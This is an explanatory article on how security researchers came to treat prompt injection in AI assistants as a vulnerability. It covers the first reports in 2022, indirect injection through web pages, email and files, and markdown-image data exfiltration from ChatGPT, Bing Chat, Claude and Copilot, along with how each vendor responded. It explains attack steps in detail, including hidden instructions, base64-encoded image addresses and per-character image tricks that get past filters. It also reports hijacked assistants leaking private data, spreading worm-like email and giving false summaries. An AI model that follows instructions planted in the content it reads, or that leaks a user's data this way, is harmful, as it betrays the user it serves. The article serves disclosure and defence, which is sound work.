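# How application security researchers and bug hunters began attacking AI assistants and agents

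## Prompt injection and the people who first reported it as a security flaw

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that writes by predicting what comes next in a text. The attacker supplies text that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or the user. When the first reports appeared in 2022, the attack could do little more than spoil a translation or make a Twitter bot post something embarrassing. It became serious as companies turned models into AI agents by connecting them to tools that let them act, for example by sending mail, browsing or running code. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language model applications since 2023, as Damianakis and Psounis note in *SoK* (2026), a survey of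 the field.

Much of the early work on prompt injection came from outside AI research. Web developers, security consultants and bug hunters (people who look for flaws in other people's products and report them, for pay, credit or a security firm) recognised a kind of flaw they already knew. They treated it as they would a website vulnerability. They built a proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone can exploit the flaw, then told the vendor and published. Academic machine learning researchers were meanwhile studying a related problem, jailbreaks, which are inputs a user gives a model to make it produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The two groups differ over who the attacker is, who is harmed and what counts as evidence.

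### One input for everything

The software behind an assistant such as ChatGPT assembles everything the model receives into a single long text, although the user sees a conversation between two parties. The text begins with the developer's instructions, usually called the system prompt, which describe what the product is for and which tools the model may use. The user's message comes next, followed by whatever else the product has fetched, such as a web page, an email, a file, the output of a tool, or notes from an earlier session. Much of this material arrives through connectors, which give the assistant access to other services such as a mailbox or file store.

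Damianakis and Psounis write the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers, as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the outside data. The model should follow instructions in s and u and treat d as material to work on. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker's text is in u. In an indirect prompt injection, it is in d, such as a web page, document or email that the assistant reads, and the victim is the assistant's own user.

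*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), illustrates the problem with a recruitment tool. The developer instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and the software adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate includes hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The model now has two instructions and cannot reliably tell which came from the employer and which from the applicant.

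The reason is that a model takes in text as tokens, chunks of about four characters on average, and computes which token is most likely to come next, given all the tokens so far. David C writes that there is "only ever 'next token'" and that nothing inside the model corresponds to data or to instructions. Developers try to add this distinction by placing markers around the parts of the context and training models to weigh them differently. In the scheme that Damianakis and Psounis draw from several vendors' documents, a developer's instructions rank high, a user's message ranks in the middle, and tool outputs, web pages and uploaded files have no authority. Training makes a model likely to follow that ranking, but nothing enforces it, and an attacker can format a passage in a web page to resemble part of the system prompt.

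Models normally pick each token with some randomness, so a text that fails once may work on the next try. Damianakis and Psounis therefore describe the attacker as looking for the text x that maximises the probability Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R is the model's reply, O is the attacker's objective and JUDGE is a yes-or-no test of whether the reply achieves it. There are also far too many candidate texts to list and block. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attack 50 tokens long has about 10^250 possible forms.

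### The first reports, May to December 2022

The earliest report on record was sent privately to OpenAI by Preamble, a small AI safety company that Jeremy McHugh and Jonathan Cefalu had founded in 2021. McHugh, the chief executive, had done doctoral research on controlled text generation, which he hoped would keep models from writing phishing emails, and he credits the team with a broad knowledge of secure coding. In Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), he recalls that the team was testing GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, in early May 2022 when it found that a carefully written input could override every instruction they had set. In one test, they gave the model a list of sentences to label true or false, then added a request to ignore that task and label a sentence about a banana as false, which the model did.

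Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reproduces the email that the company sent to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent further examples the next day and kept the matter private. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay; Preamble used the older name, responsible disclosure. The company also filed for patents on a defence that would separate "trusted" from "untrusted" tokens. In the patent application, McHugh called the flaw "command injection".

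Preamble also made the method public in a preprint dated 5 September 2022, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, by Branch, Cefalu and colleagues. Hezekiah Branch, the lead author, worked in electrical and computer engineering at Tufts University, and most of the others worked at Preamble. They wrote 40 prompts, each of which told a model to ignore its instructions and put an item into the wrong class. In the GPT-3 example they show, the model gave the wrong class a probability nearly 14 percentage points higher than the right one. They also tried the prompts on three smaller open models and counted how often the answer changed in meaning: 42.5% of the time for BERT, and 67.5% for both RoBERTa and ALBERT. Those three models fill in a blanked-out word and do not carry out requests, so the figures show that a distracting sentence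 can change a label, but not that a model will follow a stranger's instructions. The preprint used the term "adversarial examples", the usual machine learning name for inputs altered to fool a model. It also described a "major security vulnerability", but other people raised the alarm.

Riley Goodside, who had no security background, posted examples on Twitter about a week later, in September 2022. Scale AI, a later employer, lists earlier jobs as a data scientist at OkCupid, Grindr and CopyAI. Goodside told Semafor that it started with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. The game ran on GPT-3, and players soon found that they could raise their score by asking it to reward them with 20,000 points. Goodside's examples were just as simple. The prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English to French, but the text was itself an order to ignore those directions and give a set taunt as the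 translation. GPT-3 returned the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not listen to them.

Simon Willison named prompt injection on 12 September 2022. Willison is a longtime web developer who co-created the Django web framework and created Datasette, a tool for publishing data (*About me*). In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), Willison considered what Goodside's examples meant for people building products. Developers were already selling services built on GPT-3, and they made their prompts by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed. Joining them this way carried a risk familiar from web security, where user input added to a command can be run as part of it.

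Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, into an SQL command. An attacker can enter a "username" that closes the quotation early and adds another command, perhaps one that deletes a table, and the database runs both. Willison proposed the name because the prompt also joined a trusted string to an untrusted one.

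Willison also showed that an injected request could make GPT-3 print the developer's prompt, which a start-up might regard as a trade secret. Within days, Twitter users did this to a live product, a recruitment start-up's bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. They got it to recite its instructions and to threaten the president. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, logged the hijacking under *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

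Hackers and security people adopted the analogy at once. Hackaday (2022), a site for hardware and software tinkerers, opened its story of 16 September by asking what SQL injection and GPT-3 prompts had in common. A commenter on Schneier on Security (2022), security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, compared the flaw to macros in Microsoft Word, where a program also runs commands it finds inside an untrusted document. Cefalu commented there on 23 September that he had found the flaw on 3 May and had now made the report public, though Preamble's page dates the publication to 22 September. He was also promoting the phrase "Harvard Architecture Language Model", after a computer design that keeps instructions and data in separate memories.

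In December 2022, Jose Selvi of NCC Group, a British firm that tests clients' systems for weaknesses, published *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, the first thorough treatment of the flaw by a security consultancy. Selvi credits Cefalu with the first report to OpenAI and Goodside with the first public release. Selvi tried six wordings of the attack against Goodside's translation prompt. Four succeeded, and all four contained the word "translate". Selvi guessed that the attacker's text has to connect in some way with the developer's instruction, and advised testers to repeat a failed input several times before giving up on it.

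Selvi describes an attack on a prompt that contains no instruction, only an English sentence and its Spanish translation, left for the model to continue. An attacker who can insert line breaks adds several made-up pairs in which the output repeats the input, and the model follows the new pattern and echoes whatever comes next. McHugh has since argued that OpenAI created the vulnerability in January 2022, when it began training models to follow instructions, because a model that merely continues a text has no orders to override. Instruction training made the attack easy to write in plain English, but judging from Selvi's example, the weakness seems to go back further, to the practice of steering a model with the same text that carries its data.

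### Where the SQL injection analogy holds and where it fails

The analogy with SQL injection is right about the cause, since in both cases a developer combines trusted and untrusted text, and the system that receives the result follows instructions in the untrusted part. The analogy also helped web developers quickly see why a joke translation mattered, but it is a weaker guide to the remedy.

SQL injection has a clean fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's input separately, so the database never reads that input as a command, whatever characters it contains. In the post that named prompt injection, Willison hoped for something similar, an interface to GPT-3 with one slot for instructions and others for data, but he could not say whether anyone could build it. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one OpenAI model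 already had separate fields for instruction and input. Attacks in the input field still worked, because the model itself did not keep the two separate.

Other fixes failed within days. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text inside quotation marks in a strict data format, and Brian Mastenbrook found an input that got past the quoting. Others proposed using a second model to look for attacks, and Marco Buono wrote an input that also told the second model to report nothing wrong. Four days after the post that named the flaw, Willison published *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022). The post contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection and cross-site scripting (planting hostile code in a web page that others view), which Willison knew how to prevent. By April 2023 Willison had updated the original post to say that the two-slot solution looked "extremely difficult, if not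 impossible" with the current design of language models.

Three years later, David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because security staff may assume that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by restoring the database engine's inherent distinction between commands and values where a programmer has blurred it, but a language model has no such distinction to restore. Detecting attacks, marking the data and training the model to prefer its developer's instructions all try to add one, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. Researchers whose experiments Willison has described call the underlying failure "role confusion", and found that changes of style a human would hardly notice affected whom a model treated as the speaker.

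Models have no built-in border between instructions and data, but this does not prove that training could never produce a reliable one, and David C says only that full mitigation may never come. However, the record since 2022 supports the pessimists. Damianakis and Psounis report that specialists broadly agree they can contain prompt injection but cannot, in any practical sense, solve it. They add that even the strongest designs, which restrict what an agent can do whatever its model outputs, do not stop the model from confusing instructions with data.

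In 2022, Selvi still recommended a web tester's usual defences against prompt injection: accepting only input of the expected form, blocking suspect words and characters, limiting length, checking output and monitoring logs. Selvi also made one new suggestion, a trial run in which the model must repeat a random code after reading the user's input. If the model fails to repeat the code, the input has overridden its instructions. Selvi conceded that an attacker could write text that behaves in the trial and misbehaves afterwards, but thought that all the layers together would make a harmful attack nearly impossible. David C is much more sceptical of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording.

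David C replaces the comparison to SQL injection with an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so developers should consider what an attacker could do with direct use of every tool the model can reach, and remove tools until the possible harm is tolerable. David C also takes a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads something from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, an assistant that reads mail from strangers should then have no powers that one would refuse to a stranger.

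### From the user's trick to the stranger's attack

In nearly all the 2022 cases, the user of the product typed the hostile text. The victim, if there was one, was the developer, whose bot said something foolish or revealed its prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), first posted that February and later revised, examined what happens when someone other than the user writes the text, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Kai Greshake was at Saarland University and the German firm sequire technology, and several co-authors worked at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, so the paper came from academic computer security and took its categories from that field.

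The team first built a test application, a chat program on OpenAI's models with tools to search, read the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read and send email, look through an address book, and store notes in a memory. All the tools returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real system. The researchers began this work before such products were on the market. When Microsoft released Bing Chat, they tested it through the sidebar of the Edge browser, which let it read the page on display. They stored web pages on their own computers, hid instructions in comments in the pages' code, which visitors would not see, then opened the pages and talked to the assistant. They also tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, by placing instructions in the comments of a software package.

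"Not What You've Signed Up For" describes several routes by which hostile text can reach a model. The text can be on a web page that a search retrieves, or it can come by email. A short injection can make the model fetch a longer one. A web page can also insert a prompt into text that a visitor copies and pastes into ChatGPT, a trick that someone had already used to leak chats.

They sorted the harm into six classes, which they adapted from existing lists of computer threats:

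- Information gathering, which covers data exfiltration, the moving of private data out to a place the attacker controls. Bing Chat, with instructions to learn the user's name without raising suspicion, made small talk about work until a tester posing as a journalist gave one, then offered a link with a code based on the name.
- Fraud. Bing Chat told the user of a prize gift card and urged quick action to claim it.
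- Malware. The assistant recommended harmful links. In the test application, a poisoned email made the model send the same text on to everyone in the address book, as a computer worm would.
- Intrusion. The model fetched fresh orders from the attacker's server, or saved the attack in its memory, so that it returned in a later session.
- Manipulated content. Bing Chat gave false summaries, avoided *The New York Times* as a source, and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.
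- Availability. Hidden instructions kept the assistant so busy, or so garbled its searches, that it became useless.

The strength of this evidence varies with the target. The results from the test application show what a model would do with tools that few products yet had. The Bing Chat results concern a real service, but the testers kept the hostile pages on their own machines because they refused to plant instructions on the public web. The Copilot attack worked but was fragile, and it was much less effective inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, saying that open-ended conversations are hard to score. They report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attack took.

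Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it accepted the same kind of text from a web page. Microsoft seems to have filtered only users' messages.

### Who attacks whom

People soon used "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" as synonyms, and the confusion lasted. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Sander Schulhoff traces a change of mind on the question to a discussion on X involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake. Willison (2024) argues in a post that an attack is prompt injection only if a trusted string and an untrusted one have been joined. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training and involves different parties.

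| | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the hostile text | The user | The user | An outsider |
| Where it enters | The user's message | The user's message | A page, email, file or tool output |
| What it overrides | The model maker's rules on content | The application developer's instructions | The instructions of the developer and the user |
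| Who bears the harm | The public, or the maker's reputation | The developer | The user |

Damianakis and Psounis point out that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap but that neither contains the other. Making a support bot recommend a competitor is prompt injection even though it breaks no safety rule, while coaxing forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt is only jailbreaking. Greshake and colleagues did both when they hid jailbreak text in a web page to make Bing Chat give wrong summaries.

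Still, the last row of the table explains most of the difference in how people work. After a jailbreak, the person who broke the rules has text that the maker did not want to give out, and whether this harms anyone depends on what the text contains and whether it was already available in a library. After an indirect prompt injection, a particular user who asked for a summary of a web page may have lost private data to a stranger. Security teams have long called this kind of flaw a vulnerability and had a routine for dealing with it.

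Academic jailbreak research developed around a different problem from prompt injection, that of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. A typical study applies an attack to a fixed set of such requests and reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. The best-known example, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), describes an automated search for strings of apparent gibberish that make a model comply when a user adds them to a forbidden request. The method produced an effectively unlimited supply of these strings, which worked on closed commercial models as well as open ones. Willison (2023) tried one on ChatGPT and found that it worked as described. Researchers also ran experiments on injection. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) distinguishes attacks that hijack a model's task from attacks that leak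 its prompt, and reports higher success rates against more capable models.

The security researchers brought institutions such as bug bounties and the CVE catalogue with them. A bug bounty is a vendor's standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that fall within published rules, called its scope. A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE-2025-32711, for instance, is EchoLeak, an attack that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It was zero-click, meaning the victim had to do nothing beyond using the product normally.

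Such disclosure routines suit flaws that a vendor can repair, and it was unclear from the start how well prompt injection would fit. Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI, waited more than four months, and then published while it was still unfixed. Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but called it a "grey area" whether this was a new vulnerability, because it was already well known that prompts could steer a model. They expected no clear-cut defence, so they published their code and all their attack prompts to warn users and get other researchers working on the problem.

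## Stealing a conversation through a rendered image

An attacker who has hijacked an assistant still has to get the stolen data out of the chat. In the Bing Chat tests by Greshake and colleagues, the data got out only if the user clicked a link. In spring 2023, two people independently found that ChatGPT could leak a conversation without a click, because its chat page displayed images. The model could write an image address that contained a piece of the conversation, and the user's browser would request that address immediately.

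This attack is called markdown image exfiltration, and many products turned out to allow it. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists eleven products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Discord in which Johann Rehberger, one of the two discoverers, found and reported the flaw.

### From the chat window to the attacker's log

Chat assistants write their replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting plain text. An exclamation mark followed by a description in square brackets and an address in round brackets makes an image. The chat page converts this notation into HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser then requests the picture from the server at that address, as it would for an image on any other page.

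The attack has four steps:

1. Hostile text enters the chat. The user may paste it in unknowingly, or it may be in a web page, file or piece of code that the user asks the assistant to read.
2. The model follows the text and adds an image to its reply. The address points to the attacker's server and ends in a question mark followed by data from the chat. Websites normally use this last part of an address, the query string, for values such as search terms.
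3. The browser requests the image without asking the user.
4. The attacker's server logs the request, including the data, and returns a transparent image one pixel wide, so the user sees nothing odd.

Web servers commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so an attacker can collect the data with an ordinary server. The model needs no web access or tools, because the browser makes the connection.

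Addresses cannot contain spaces and certain other characters, so the model usually encodes the stolen text first. One common method, base64, splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 characters. A summary of 200 plain English characters takes up 200 bytes, or 67 groups of three with the last one padded, and becomes 268 characters in base64. An address with room for 2,000 base64 characters can carry 1,500 bytes, roughly 250 English words. Base64 also looks like gibberish, so a user who sees the address is unlikely to recognise the conversation in it.

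An attacker who wants more than 250 words can steal a link to the data instead. *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how this worked in September 2023 with plugins, the connectors ChatGPT then offered. Text on a web page told ChatGPT to document the whole conversation using any plugin the user had switched on. The plugin produced a file and returned its address, which ChatGPT put into the image request. In one test the file was a video with the conversation in its subtitles. ChatGPT asked for extra confirmation when Rehberger's text requested a "backup", but not when it said to "document" the chat.

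### Two discoveries

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer at Netograph, found the image leak at the end of March 2023. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes Samoilenko's test of the method on that month's release of ChatGPT. The attack starts on a website that the attacker controls, where a script adds hostile instructions to any text a visitor copies. When the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, perhaps to ask for a summary, the reply includes an invisible one-pixel image. A further instruction could make ChatGPT add such an image to every later answer, sending the attacker each new question as the user asked it.

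In one demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT to fix a short login function, and the attacker's server received the corrected code with the password still in it. Samoilenko also put up a website where anyone could generate a poisoned passage to paste into a chat and then watch the data arrive.

Samoilenko warned that the attack was harder than it sounded. A prompt that worked once could fail on the next attempt. The result also depended on the earlier conversation, how the user phrased the next request and where in the copied text the instructions sat. Recent questions and code were easy to steal, but attempts to get passwords or access keys specifically rarely succeeded. If the service was slow, the user might see the long address appear piece by piece.

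Samoilenko also wrote that the attack "doesn't take advantage of any vulnerabilities" and merely combined several tricks. Each part worked as intended: websites can change what a visitor copies, ChatGPT follows instructions, Markdown supports images, and browsers load them. Samoilenko still thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from showing Markdown images. Willison shared the work on 14 April 2023 and called it ingenious.

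Rehberger found the same behaviour independently in early April and reported it first in Bing Chat, where the victim did not have to paste anything because the assistant could read the open page. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* (2023), the hostile text is on a web page, where it could be a reader's comment or an advertisement. Its instructions were to continue normally for two turns, to show how lasting the attacker's control was, and then to write an image address ending in a 200-character summary of the page and the conversation, in base64, with any passwords on the page. Rehberger had planted a secret further down the page, and it appeared in the server's log with the rest.

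Samoilenko's version depended on the user pasting text carelessly, and Samoilenko agreed that users were responsible for checking what they pasted. In Rehberger's version, the user only had to talk to the assistant about a page where a stranger had been able to write. That made a much stronger case for calling the leak a security flaw, and Rehberger reported it as one to Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Three vendors, three answers

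| Product | Rehberger's report | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | By 15 June 2023, allowed images only from a few hosts of its own |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | Declined to act; added a partial check in December 2023 |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | By 26 July 2023, made users click before an image loads |

Microsoft used a content security policy, a standard web security tool. The policy is a set of rules that a web server sends with a page, telling the browser which hosts (named computers on the internet) it may load images, scripts and other material from. Rehberger found that the new policy for Bing Chat allowed images from four hosts, all Bing's own, so the assistant could still show pictures it had generated. Hostile text could still make Bing Chat write the attacker's image address, but the browser would not send the request. Rehberger could see only the policy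 and said that Microsoft might have made other changes too. Bing Chat also seemed to have blacklisted the domain Rehberger used for testing, which a real attacker could get around by buying a new one.

In his attack on Claude, Rehberger hid the instructions in the middle of a short biography of Albert Einstein and uploaded the file to a chat. Claude replied with an image address that contained a summary of the user's earlier messages. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Anthropic responded by blocking the image until the user clicked a "Show Image" button. This stopped the automatic leak, but a curious user could still send the data with one click. Rehberger called the fix imperfect and hoped for a better one.

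OpenAI told Rehberger that displaying Markdown images was a feature and that it planned no changes. Rehberger had warned that plugins would let outsiders trigger the leak remotely, and he demonstrated this in May 2023 in *ChatGPT Plugins*. A user asked ChatGPT to read a web page through a plugin, text on the page took over the chat, and the attacker's server received a summary that included a password the user had typed earlier. OpenAI could reasonably have blamed the user for the copied-text attack, but not for this one, because the user had only asked ChatGPT to read a page.

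In November 2023 OpenAI began letting customers build GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. Rehberger built one called "The Thief". It offered a game of tic-tac-toe but first asked for an email address and password, which it sent out in a hidden image. When Rehberger tried to make it public, OpenAI's automatic review rejected it, apparently because the instructions contained words such as "steal", but accepted a slightly reworded version. Prompt injection was unnecessary because the developer was the attacker. According to Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, OpenAI closed Rehberger's report after two days as "Not Applicable". SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reported that Rehberger published the findings on 12 December.

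OpenAI started checking image addresses a little over a week later. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT web page now sent its address to OpenAI's server and loaded the image only if the server classified the address as safe. OpenAI did not publish its criteria. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger welcomed the change but got around it the same morning. Rehberger had put up 36 images, one for each letter and digit, and asked ChatGPT to spell out the stolen text by displaying them in order. The image for "a" passed the check and the one for "d" did not, for no visible reason, but nine images passed in all, which was enough to leak the word "hi".

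### Why a check on addresses is weaker than a list of hosts

Microsoft's policy lists the four computers that may receive a request, all of which Microsoft runs. The attacker's server therefore never gets a request, whatever the model writes into the address.

OpenAI's check cannot always detect private data in an address. An image file called "a" may be a harmless picture or the first letter of a password. If N different addresses on a server the attacker can read pass the check, each request can carry log₂ N bits of information. Nine addresses give about 3.2 bits, and 36 give about 5.2, enough for one letter or digit per request. At that rate, the 200-character summary that once fit in one request would take 200. Browsers also reuse images they have already loaded, so a repeated letter may never reach the server, and requests can arrive out of order. *Silent Egress* (2026), a laboratory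 study of agents that preview links, found that splitting a secret over several requests cut one measure of leakage by 73%. These obstacles slow an attacker down considerably, but a short password or a medical diagnosis takes few letters to send.

A browser applies a content security policy to every image on the page, and anyone can read the policy. But OpenAI's check ran only if the app called it, and at first only the web version did. The iPhone app had no check in December 2023, and the Mac app launched without one in 2024. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the approach "half-baked" because OpenAI could simply have blocked images from other domains.

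A list of allowed hosts can also fail if outsiders can use one of them. Willison's running list of these attacks includes two cases from late 2023. Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, loaded images only from Google's own domain, but Google lets anyone run small programs there through Apps Script, and an attacker could use one to collect the data. The writing assistant Writer allowed images from all of CloudFront, Amazon's public hosting service. Kai Greshake and the security firm PromptArmor put instructions in white text on a white page, and Writer's assistant sent them part of the user's private files through a CloudFront address. Writer first replied that this was not a security issue, but the leak appeared to be closed within two weeks.

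OpenAI's check had the same weakness, because it trusted some domains whatever the rest of the address contained. Tenable, a security company, found that the check always accepted links on Bing's domain. Bing's search results use links on that domain that redirect to the actual sites, so Tenable could use these links to load images from its own indexed sites. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reported the bypass as still unfixed.

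Rehberger had meanwhile found two trusted domains where an outsider could read the server logs. One belonged to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which gives each customer's file storage an address under a common domain. Rehberger opened a storage account there. ChatGPT by then kept a record of the user's recent conversations in its system prompt, and a hostile document made it send that record to the account. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that an attacker needs a site that the check trusts, a way to send it data, and a way to see what it received. OpenAI had known about this bypass since October 2024.

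Around August 2025 OpenAI tightened the check, and in January 2026 it published the new rule. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to anyone's chats, has already seen that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, ChatGPT warns the user or looks for another source. OpenAI reasoned that an address that existed before a conversation is unlikely to contain anything from it. The rule blocks the original attack because the crawler won't have seen an address that ends in a new summary of someone's chat.

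OpenAI also defends its decision not to use a list of trusted sites. It argues that trusted sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. Tenable found the first problem in OpenAI's own check. Neither problem applies to a list as short as Microsoft's, provided that its hosts do not redirect and outsiders cannot use them. The main drawback of such a list is that the assistant cannot show pictures from the rest of the web, which OpenAI wanted it to do.

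Attackers can still spell out stolen text under the new rule. Rehberger points out in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (2026) that anyone with a fair-sized blog probably has 36 pages that the crawler knows, and could assign a letter or digit to each. With thousands of pages, an attacker could assign one to each common word and send a 20-word summary in only 20 requests. Rehberger suggests refusing to load the same address twice in a session, which would make repeated letters much harder to send. OpenAI's paper on the rule also acknowledges the problem. Rehberger concludes that attacks have become more complex but that the leak is not solved.

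### A known flaw that keeps returning

By June 2024 the flaw was familiar. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* described its appearance in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant inside the code editor VS Code, as "the same vulnerability we see time and time again". Rehberger had put instructions in a comment in a source code file. When a programmer asked Copilot to explain the file, the reply included an image address containing codes and names from earlier in the chat. Rehberger reported this in February 2024, and GitHub confirmed a fix in June. As far as Rehberger could tell, Copilot Chat no longer displayed Markdown images, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*.

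A year later Omer Mayraz, a security researcher, found a way to get private source code out of Copilot Chat on GitHub's website, again through images. The browser accepted images only from GitHub's own hosts, but GitHub runs a service that fetches outside images for users, under addresses that GitHub signs. Mayraz prepared one signed address for each character, and hidden instructions in a proposed code change made Copilot spell out the private code as a sequence of these images. Underhill (2025), in *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*, reports a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. GitHub responded by turning images off in the chat.

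In October 2025 the security company Checkmarx showed Copilot Chat sending a programmer's secret access key to an outside server. The request went out even though no picture appeared on screen. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, declined to treat this as a vulnerability. In a reply reprinted in Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, it said that the attack requires several non-default actions by the user, does not work reliably, and affects people who are supposed to open only code they trust. These are fair points about how likely the attack is, but programmers often open a stranger's code to find out whether they can trust it. Microsoft had earlier called the same kind of leak in Bing Chat a flaw and fixed it.

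The flaw returns partly because vendors still disagree about whether it is a flaw. Each component works as designed, as Samoilenko noted in 2023, and a vendor can regard the combination as a risk that the user accepts. Sometimes a vendor does not respond. PromptArmor reported a zero-click image leak in HuggingChat, an app for talking to open models, on 1 December 2025 and published *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* after hearing nothing back.

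The flaw also returns because fixing it in one product does not protect the next. Software that handles Markdown normally displays images, so every new app has the flaw unless someone remembers to remove it. Even within OpenAI, Rehberger expects some developers to ship features without the address check because they don't know about it, a problem Rehberger had often seen before in security work.

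Willison (2025) gives a more general reason in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can make an assistant steal from its user if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The first two are most of what people want from an assistant, so vendors usually try to remove the third. But a feature that can send information out may be hard to recognize, because a developer who adds image support thinks of it as a display feature.

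In May 2026 the security company Permiso published an attack that worked on ChatGPT after OpenAI had tightened its check. Permiso's researchers added instructions to an ordinary web page, opened it in Firefox and used the option to have ChatGPT summarise the page. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, followed by a fake security alert containing the attacker's link. In other versions the alert included an image from the attacker's storage, such as a QR code that would take the user's phone to a site chosen by the attacker. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* calls this phishing from inside a trusted product, since nothing on the screen distinguished the attacker's words from ChatGPT's own.

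The attack leaked less data than the earlier ones. When the image loaded, the attacker's server learned the user's internet address, the type of browser and when ChatGPT answered. This would confirm that a particular person had read a particular page. Permiso did not show any text from the conversation leaving the chat. The image addresses were fixed, so they could not carry a summary, and OpenAI's rule allows a fixed address once its crawler has seen it. The rule covers private data in the image address, but not the internet address that a browser reveals to every server it contacts. OpenAI first marked the report as not reproducible. After Permiso revised it, OpenAI marked it as not applicable and then as a duplicate of an earlier report.

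An assistant that blocks outside images entirely, as Google's Gemini does, can still leak data through links. Checkmarx showed that a hijacked Gemini could write a link with stolen data in its address, which the user would send with one click. Google removes known malicious links, but a newly registered domain is not on any blacklist. Google closed the report as infeasible to fix, since an assistant that cannot give links is much less useful. In January 2024, Amazon fixed a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer showing links at all.

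The attack may not even need a click if the assistant replies through a messaging app. Slack, Telegram and similar apps fetch the page behind a link to show a preview, so the request reaches the attacker's server before anyone clicks. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, was vulnerable to this by default when used through Telegram.

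## Poisoned documents, emails and web pages

Samoilenko's 2023 copied-text attack worked only if the victim pasted the attacker's text into the chat. Vendors removed that obstacle when they let assistants read web pages, shared files, mailboxes and workplace messages for the user. An outsider can now leave text in one of those places, and the victim may never see it. In the worst cases, the victim triggers the attack just by asking the assistant an ordinary question about work.

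### How a stranger's text reaches the assistant

The simplest route is a page that the user asks the assistant to summarise. Many pages let strangers write on them, so the page's owner need not be hostile. Researchers at Tenable set up blogs with dummy content, left instructions in the comment section and asked ChatGPT to summarise the posts. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), the model that read the page followed the instructions, and an attacker could leave similar comments on many popular blogs and news sites. A shared file works the same way, and an attacker can also send it to a chosen person. Google Docs, for instance, lets people share a document with someone who never asked for it.

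In both cases the user picked the page or file, but with retrieval the software picks what the model reads. A company's mail, documents and chats are far too long to fit into a model's context, so the product searches them for passages that seem relevant to the user's question and gives the model the best matches along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats in this way.

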